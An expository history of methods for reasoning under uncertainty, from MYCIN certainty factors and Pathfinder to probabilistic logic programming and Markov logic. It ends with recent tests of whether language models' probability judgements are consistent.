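Wise and Henrion compared several methods on a set of eleven rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor. The rules did not determine a complete joint distribution, so Wise and Henrion used the one with maximum entropy as the standard. In one test, the probabilities for the intermediate conclusions differed from the standard by an average of .24 for MYCIN, .36 for fuzzy logic, and only .08 for a method that assumed independence. Three other tests gave similar results, but Wise and Henrion regarded the experiment mainly as an illustration of how to make such comparisons.

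*Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013), also from 1986, extended the work to 36 small examples. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the standard, 0 meant no better than random guessing, and -1 meant the largest possible error. MYCIN averaged .998 on its best set of rules and .517 on its worst.

Some individual errors were extreme. Suppose a rule requires both A and B. A has a probability of .98 from the start, and B has a probability of .01 until a test proves it true. "A and B" should now have a probability of about .98. But A has a certainty factor of 0, because nothing has changed the belief in it, and B has a certainty factor of 1. MYCIN assigns "A and B" the smaller factor, 0, which leaves its probability at about .01.

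Wise also tried to repair one of MYCIN's faults. If evidence counts against a rule's premise, the conclusion should usually become less likely, but MYCIN ignores the rule. A version that corrected this did worse overall, and its lowest average score was .011. When evidence supported one condition and opposed another, the new version used only the unfavourable condition and changed the conclusion's likelihood too much. The original avoided this by leaving the likelihood unchanged, so two of its errors had partly cancelled out.

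These experiments calculated the certainty factors from known probabilities. In practice, builders adjust the numbers until a program gives good answers. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore had a computer find the best possible numbers for each method. They used 109 small networks, each with two findings and one conclusion, and tried 25 combinations of evidence on each:

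| Method | Numbers to choose | Typical error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed amount for each finding | 3 | .048 |
| MYCIN | 5 | .048 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | .047 |
| Model that assumes independent findings | 4 | .006 |

MYCIN did as well as PROSPECTOR here, but neither did noticeably better than simple addition. All three methods have trouble when two findings together are much stronger evidence than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a machine has a .1 chance of being faulty if its temperature and pressure are both normal, .2 if only one is high, and .9 if both are. Each high reading alone adds .1, so addition predicts .3 when both are high. The independence model avoids this error because it has a separate number for each combination of findings.

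The comparison was somewhat unfair to MYCIN and PROSPECTOR because it left out rules with "and" in the premise. A rule for "high temperature and high pressure" could have represented the combined effect of the two.

### What happened when people chose the numbers

Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, gave this machine to 60 volunteers from an aerospace company. Each volunteer first practised diagnosing it until about 85% of their answers were correct, which was close to the best possible. They then built a small expert system using one of six methods, and could test and adjust it for as long as they liked. EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN, allowed them to write rules with "and". The table shows how often the finished systems were right:

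| Method | Both readings normal or both high | One normal and one high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy logic | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

EMYCIN's certainty factors did as well as the other methods when the two readings agreed. When the readings conflicted, EMYCIN was right less than a third of the time, although a program that always answered "working" would have been right in about 80% of those cases. The readings conflicted in about 30% of all cases, so EMYCIN's overall accuracy would be about 72%, compared with 83% for the independence model.

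The volunteers who used EMYCIN understood the machine. During practice, they were no more likely than the others to diagnose a fault from conflicting readings. But they gave their rules numbers that were too high for a single abnormal reading. Vaughan and colleagues suggested that the volunteers found it hard to make the rules work for both kinds of case because they could not easily see how the numbers interacted. With each method, at least one volunteer built a very accurate system, so the task was possible with certainty factors. But certainty factors were supposed to have the advantage that an expert could choose each one separately.

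### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, a much larger system, helped pathologists diagnose 51 lymph node diseases from tissue samples. Its builders first used their own method, inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, then replaced it with Bayes' theorem without telling the expert who was testing the program. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called the result "fantastic."

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper from 1988, followed this up with a formal test. The test compared the original method with two others that used the same probabilities from the expert. One was simple Bayes, which critics called "idiot Bayes". The other was odds-likelihood updating, which also assumes that findings are independent given the absence of each disease. Odds-likelihood updating is closely related to MYCIN's formula for merging evidence, but the test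 did not include MYCIN itself.

The expert rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his own beliefs. Heckerman also measured the harm from wrong diagnoses by asking the expert how large a risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid each possible mistake. He expressed this risk in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

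| Method | Best diagnosis, out of 24 cases | Average harm, in micromorts | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.5 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.3 |
| Original method | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Using the original method instead of simple Bayes was as bad for a patient as an extra 1% risk of death. This is strong evidence that the choice of method can matter, but we can conclude little from it about Dempster-Shafer theory, because the builders had applied the theory badly. Their version could not count evidence against a disease, so even a finding that ruled a disease out left that disease's score unchanged.

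Odds-likelihood updating did no more harm than simple Bayes, although the expert gave its probabilities a lower rating. A simplified version of Heckerman's explanation shows how this can happen. Suppose three diseases are equally likely, and a patient has ten findings. Each finding occurs in 80% of people with disease A, 60% with B and 20% with C. Both methods put A first, but they give it very different probabilities:

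| Disease | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A | .95 | .57 |
| B | .05 | .43 |
| C | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The findings are more common in B than in the average of A and C, so odds-likelihood updating counts each one in favour of B as well as A. After ten findings, A and B both look probable, and scaling the results to add up to 1 leaves them fairly close. A program that only names the most likely disease will give the same answer with either method. But a surgeon who operates only when the probability is above .8 would operate with one method and order more tests with the other.

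In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood results. Heckerman thought simple Bayes was overconfident in these cases because it treated related findings as independent. Odds-likelihood updating did the same, but its tendency to even out the probabilities partly offset the overconfidence.

Simple Bayes also had trouble with probabilities of zero. If a table says that a finding never occurs with a disease, observing that finding rules out the disease, whatever the other evidence. The study originally had 26 cases, but Heckerman left out two in which both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a history of the project, says that the expert had been too quick to assign a probability of zero to many events.

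The team later built a version of Pathfinder that used a belief network, and *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found that the improvement was worth the cost of building the network.

### Patients with several diseases

Pathfinder could work on the assumption that each patient had only one disease, but that assumption fails in general medicine. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013), a paper from 1993, compared three methods on 20 difficult cases from a medical journal, using the same probabilities for about 600 diseases. The methods were a noisy-OR network, simple Bayes, and a method mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's formula for merging evidence.

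The first patient had four disorders. The noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above .5, and simple Bayes gave none, because it assumes that only one disease is present. The method equivalent to MYCIN's formula gave a probability above .5 to 43 of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR network ranked as most likely.

The error arises because MYCIN's formula updates each disease separately, so one cough can count as full evidence for every disease that causes coughing. The same failure to explain away misled Mr Holmes about the earthquake. Heckerman and Shwe had expected the probabilities to be too high, but the size of the error surprised them.

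Errors like this are less serious in a program that only has to choose antibiotics, because one drug may cover many of the organisms on an inflated list. They are much more harmful when each disease needs a different treatment, or when a doctor has to weigh the probability of a disease against the danger of an operation.

The noisy-OR network agreed best with the true diagnoses overall, but in three cases with a single disorder it ranked the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th. It also took up to three hours per case on a desktop computer of the time, while each of the other methods took less than a second.

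## Joining logic and probability since the 1990s

A belief network has a fixed list of variables. Heckerman's network for Mr Holmes has a node for each of his two neighbours, so an engineer who wants to add a third has to draw another node and fill in another table. A logical rule such as "any person X calls if the alarm is sounding and X hears it" can cover any number of neighbours. In the early 1990s, researchers found a way to use such rules and still have a joint distribution, by attaching the probabilities to basic facts and treating the rules as certain.

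### Uncertain facts and certain rules

Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, turned each uncertain rule into a certain rule with an extra condition. For example, a cold does not always make people sneeze, so Poole's rule is "if someone has a cold, and the cold causes sneezing, that person sneezes". The probability is assigned to the fact "the cold causes sneezing", which is independent of the other basic facts. Poole showed that this method can represent any belief network with discrete variables, such as those with the values yes and no.

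One of Poole's examples is a circuit of three inverters in a row. A working inverter turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". Each inverter works with probability .95, passes the signal on unchanged with probability .03, and always gives "off" with probability .02. Suppose the input and the final output are both off. Three working inverters would have turned "off" into "on", so at least one is faulty. Poole's method finds eight explanations, such as "the last inverter always gives off". It multiplies the probabilities of the facts in each explanation, then adds the products. The probability that the middle inverter works falls from .95 to .76.

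Adding is correct here because no two of the eight explanations can both be true. Poole left it to the user to write rules that guarantee this.

Two years later, Sato's *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* gave a more general definition. It starts with a joint distribution over the basic facts. Each complete choice of which facts are true, together with the rules, determines one possible world. The probability of any sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. This is the distribution semantics, and most later languages of this kind use it with independent facts. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) lists versions of the idea going back to a 1991 paper by Dantsin.

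Sato's definition also covers infinitely many facts, such as an endless series of coin tosses. He criticised Poole's version for leaving these out. He then showed how a program could learn the probabilities of facts by observing only the conclusions. In one test with 100 samples, the program estimated true probabilities of .3, .5 and .2 as .35, .50 and .16.

Under this definition, no rule may have a basic fact as its conclusion, a restriction that *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) calls the disjointness condition. Adding a rule therefore never changes the probability that a user gave to a basic fact. This preserves part of the modularity that MYCIN's builders had wanted.

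### Two proofs that share a fact

In 2007, De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, in *ProbLog*, introduced a language that adds probabilities to Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, used it for another version of the alarm story. The program has three independent facts:

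- There is a burglary: .1.
- There is an earthquake: .2.
- John hears the alarm if it sounds: .7.

It also has three rules. The alarm sounds if there is a burglary, the alarm sounds if there is an earthquake, and John calls if the alarm sounds and he hears it.

There are two ways to prove that John calls. One uses the burglary and John hearing the alarm, and has probability .1 × .7, or .07. The other uses the earthquake and John hearing the alarm, and has probability .2 × .7, or .14. Adding the two gives .21, which is too high because it counts twice the worlds with both a burglary and an earthquake. The formula for independent evidence, x + y - xy, gives .2002, which is also too high because both proofs depend on whether John hears the alarm.

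The three facts give eight possible worlds, and John calls in three of them:

| Burglary | Earthquake | John hears | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | .014 |
| Yes | No | Yes | .056 |
| No | Yes | Yes | .126 |

The correct probability is the total, .196. Explaining away also follows from the worlds. John's call raises the probability of a burglary from .1 to .36, and then confirming an earthquake returns it to .1.

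Treating the proofs as independent causes only a small error here, and sometimes it causes none. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, described a network in which one point connects to another either directly, with probability .9, or through two links with probabilities .8 and .5. Adding the probabilities of the two routes, .9 and .4, gives an impossible 1.3. Because the routes share no links, the formula x + y - xy gives the correct answer, .94. To determine whether the formula applies, a program has to keep the proofs, not just their probabilities.

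ProbLog also assumes that its rules list every way a conclusion can be true. If the alarm could sound for some other reason, .196 would be only a lower limit. Poole handled this by adding a fact for "some other reason", which works like the leak in a noisy-OR.

### Counting worlds by their weight

Listing the worlds soon becomes impractical, as it did in Nilsson's method. Fierens and colleagues therefore converted the program into a logical formula. In this formula, the alarm sounds if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and John calls if and only if the alarm sounds and he hears it. Each fact has one weight for being true and another for being false, such as .1 and .9 for the burglary. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of its facts. Weighted model counting adds the weights of all the worlds in which a formula is true.

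A program can do this without listing the worlds if it first rewrites the formula. "John calls" becomes "John hears the alarm, and either there is a burglary, or there is no burglary but there is an earthquake". The calculation is then:

.7 × (.1 + .9 × .2) = .196

Multiplying is correct because the parts joined by "and" have no facts in common, and adding is correct because the parts joined by "or" cannot both be true. Fixed arithmetic on the numbers therefore gives the right answer, but only after the program has used the logical structure to arrange the formula this way.

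Rewriting the formula is the slow step. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem, and the rewritten formula can be exponentially long. But once a program has the rewritten formula, it can answer many questions quickly by changing the weights.

Kimmig and colleagues noted that even a network with a few dozen links can easily have about a million routes between two points. One earlier system, which corrected for each overlap between proofs separately, could reportedly handle about ten proofs. Their implementation stored the formula as a compact diagram and could handle tens of thousands.

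For larger problems, they calculated a range. The proofs found so far give a lower limit, and treating every unfinished proof as a success gives an upper limit. In the network example, a program that has found the direct link and only the first half of the other route can put the answer between .9 and .98. Unlike the ranges in INFERNO, this one shrinks to a single value if the program has time to finish.

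ProbLog also permits circular rules, which the designers of EMYCIN had to block. In another example from Fierens and colleagues, each of two friends has a .2 chance of smoking because of stress, and a .3 chance of being influenced by the other if the other smokes. The probability that either friend in particular smokes is .2 + .8 × .2 × .3, or .248. A careless conversion to a formula would allow a world in which each smokes only because the other does. ProbLog excludes that world because every conclusion must ultimately rest on basic facts.

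### Markov logic

In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) again attached numbers to the rules, but these numbers are weights, not probabilities. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. A formula with weight w multiplies the weight of every world in which it is true by e^w. Dividing each world's weight by the total for all worlds gives its probability. These probabilities always form a proper joint distribution, so Markov logic obeys the laws of probability.

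The difficulty is in saying what a particular weight means. Suppose "the alarm is sounding" has a weight of about 1.39, which multiplies a world's weight by 4. An engineer then adds "if the alarm is sounding, there has been a burglary", with the same weight:

| Alarm | Burglary | World's weight before | World's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 16 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 4 |
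| No | No | 1 | 4 |

Before the change, the probability of an alarm is 8/10, or .80. Afterwards it is 20/28, or .71, although the weight on "the alarm is sounding" is the same and nobody has learned anything about the alarm. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks* (2021) explains that influence in these networks has no direction, so any part of a formula can affect any other part.

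Adding people can have the same effect. Suppose the only formula is "for any person X, if the alarm is sounding, X calls", again with a weight of 1.39. The probability of an alarm is .38 with one neighbour and .009 with ten, even before Holmes knows whether any of them has called. In the ProbLog program, the probability of an alarm is .28 however many neighbours there are.

The two approaches are still closely related. Fierens and colleagues showed that a ProbLog program has an equivalent in Markov logic once its rules are written out for particular individuals. The rules become formulas that every world must satisfy, and a fact with probability p has a weight of ln(p) if it is true and ln(1 - p) if it is false. *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2013) describes how to use weighted model counting for Markov logic as well.

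### Links with the schemes of the 1980s

In ProbLog, the three worlds in which John calls are what Bundy would have called the incidence of the sentence "John calls". Bundy's users had to find suitable sets of worlds for their sentences, but a ProbLog user supplies only facts and rules, and the program works out the worlds. It can do this because the facts are independent.

The resemblance does not show that Bundy influenced the later work, and neither Poole nor Sato cites him. Sato cited Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic*, mainly to point out that Nilsson had paid little attention to giving consistent probabilities to all sentences about an infinite domain. Sato also cited Pearl's 1988 book on belief networks.

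Poole wrote that his way of finding explanations could be seen as generalising de Kleer's ATMS to rules with variables. He also cited Doyle's 1983 article on replacing numbers with reasons, but disagreed that arguments were an alternative to probability. He saw explanations as arguments whose purpose was to calculate probabilities.

### Inference in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work is on reducing the computation needed for counting. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (May 2026) concerns series of related problems, where a program can reuse work from one count in the next. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (also May 2026) is part of research on lifted inference, which saves work by treating interchangeable individuals together. For example, if 100 neighbours each have a .7 chance of hearing the alarm, there are 2^100 combinations of who hears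 it, but only 101 possibilities for how many do.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a user can supply exact, independent probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) deals with facts that are not independent in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) adds belief functions to probabilistic logic programs. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) addresses how to calculate the variance of a weighted model count, which is useful when the weights are uncertain.

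Some programs have rules that allow more than one consistent outcome. Suppose Ann covers a shift unless Bob does, and Bob covers it unless Ann does. Either Ann or Bob could cover it, and the rules give no reason to prefer one over the other. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (August 2026) compares several ways to handle such cases. One system, smProbLog, divides the probability between the outcomes, so an equal division gives "Ann covers the shift" a probability of .5. Another approach, credal semantics, gives a range, here from 0 to 1. The two approaches reflect an old disagreement about whether a single number can represent ignorance.

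*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (March 2026) extends ProbLog to questions about what would have happened under different conditions. One such question is whether John, who called, would still have called without a burglary. He would have if there was an earthquake. The worlds where there was an earthquake and he called have a total probability of .14, and dividing by .196, the probability that he called, gives .71. The probability of the call alone is not enough to answer this question.

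### Do language models' probabilities obey the rules?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a probability for almost any sentence. They process the sentences themselves, so they are not purely numeric mechanisms in Bundy's sense. A model could use the wording of "the coin landed heads and did not land heads" to assign it a probability of zero. But nothing in the way a model answers forces its probabilities to be consistent with one another.

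In March 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that GPT-4's judgements systematically broke the laws of probability. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite tended not to add up to 1, and it also tended to break the rule connecting "and" and "or". The errors resembled those that people make. A month later, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) introduced a set of questions for testing such rules and gave examples of models breaking them.

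More recent models do well on the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. *OptimismBench* (2026), from July, tested it with 50 items in English:

| Model | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% |
| Mistral Large | 10% |

Results varied somewhat by language. Haiku's rate was 15% in Chinese, and Sonnet's only violations among ten languages were in Japanese, at 5%.

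However, a program would also score 0% if it always took the minimum of the two probabilities, or always multiplied them, and either rule can give a badly wrong probability for "A and B".

*Beyond Calibration* (September 2026) tested the complement rule, which requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. It compared Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, with Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. Jev's violation was .064. Qwen's was .122 when it wrote its probabilities in words or figures, and .293 when the researchers took them from its predictions for the first piece of text in the answer.

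Jev still had a clear bias towards agreeing with whatever statement it was given. When exactly one of three labels had to be correct, its probabilities for the three added up to about 1.14. It also gave different probabilities depending on whether the question was yes-or-no or multiple-choice.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a much stricter test the same month, checking four inequalities that connect conditional probabilities with ordinary ones. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area, or about one case in 500. But the test counted any error of more than a hundred-millionth as a failure. The researchers also estimated the probabilities with a method called sAwMIL, so the result does not show how often the probabilities that models state are inconsistent.

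Tests like these are easy to run because they don't require the right answers, but a model can pass them without any information about the subject. A model that gives a probability of .5 for every yes-or-no question obeys the complement rule, so Spiegelhalter's check of probabilities against real outcomes is still necessary.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

Another approach is to have the language model describe the problem and leave the arithmetic to a solver. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), from June, describes a method with four steps:

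1. A language model invents a situation in ordinary words, with a question about it.
2. A language model translates the situation into a program in Pyro, a language for describing joint distributions.
3. A solver runs the program and estimates, by simulation, the probability of each answer given the evidence.
4. The researchers train a language model to give the same probabilities when it reads the situation in words.

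The solver is used only to prepare the training examples. After training, the language model answers by itself, so its probabilities may be closer to the solver's but can still contradict one another.

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, from April 2026, also concerns language models and probabilistic programs. It cites two related designs from 2025: Justin Domke's *Large Language Bayes*, and *BIRD*, Yu Feng and three colleagues' framework for Bayesian inference with language models.

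If a solver calculates the final answers exactly, all the answers from one program obey the laws of probability, but their accuracy still depends on the program. If a language model wrote a separate fact for the reliability of each of the three reports about Chernobyl, the solver would count their shared interview three times. The solver could not detect this mistake, because the program is consistent.
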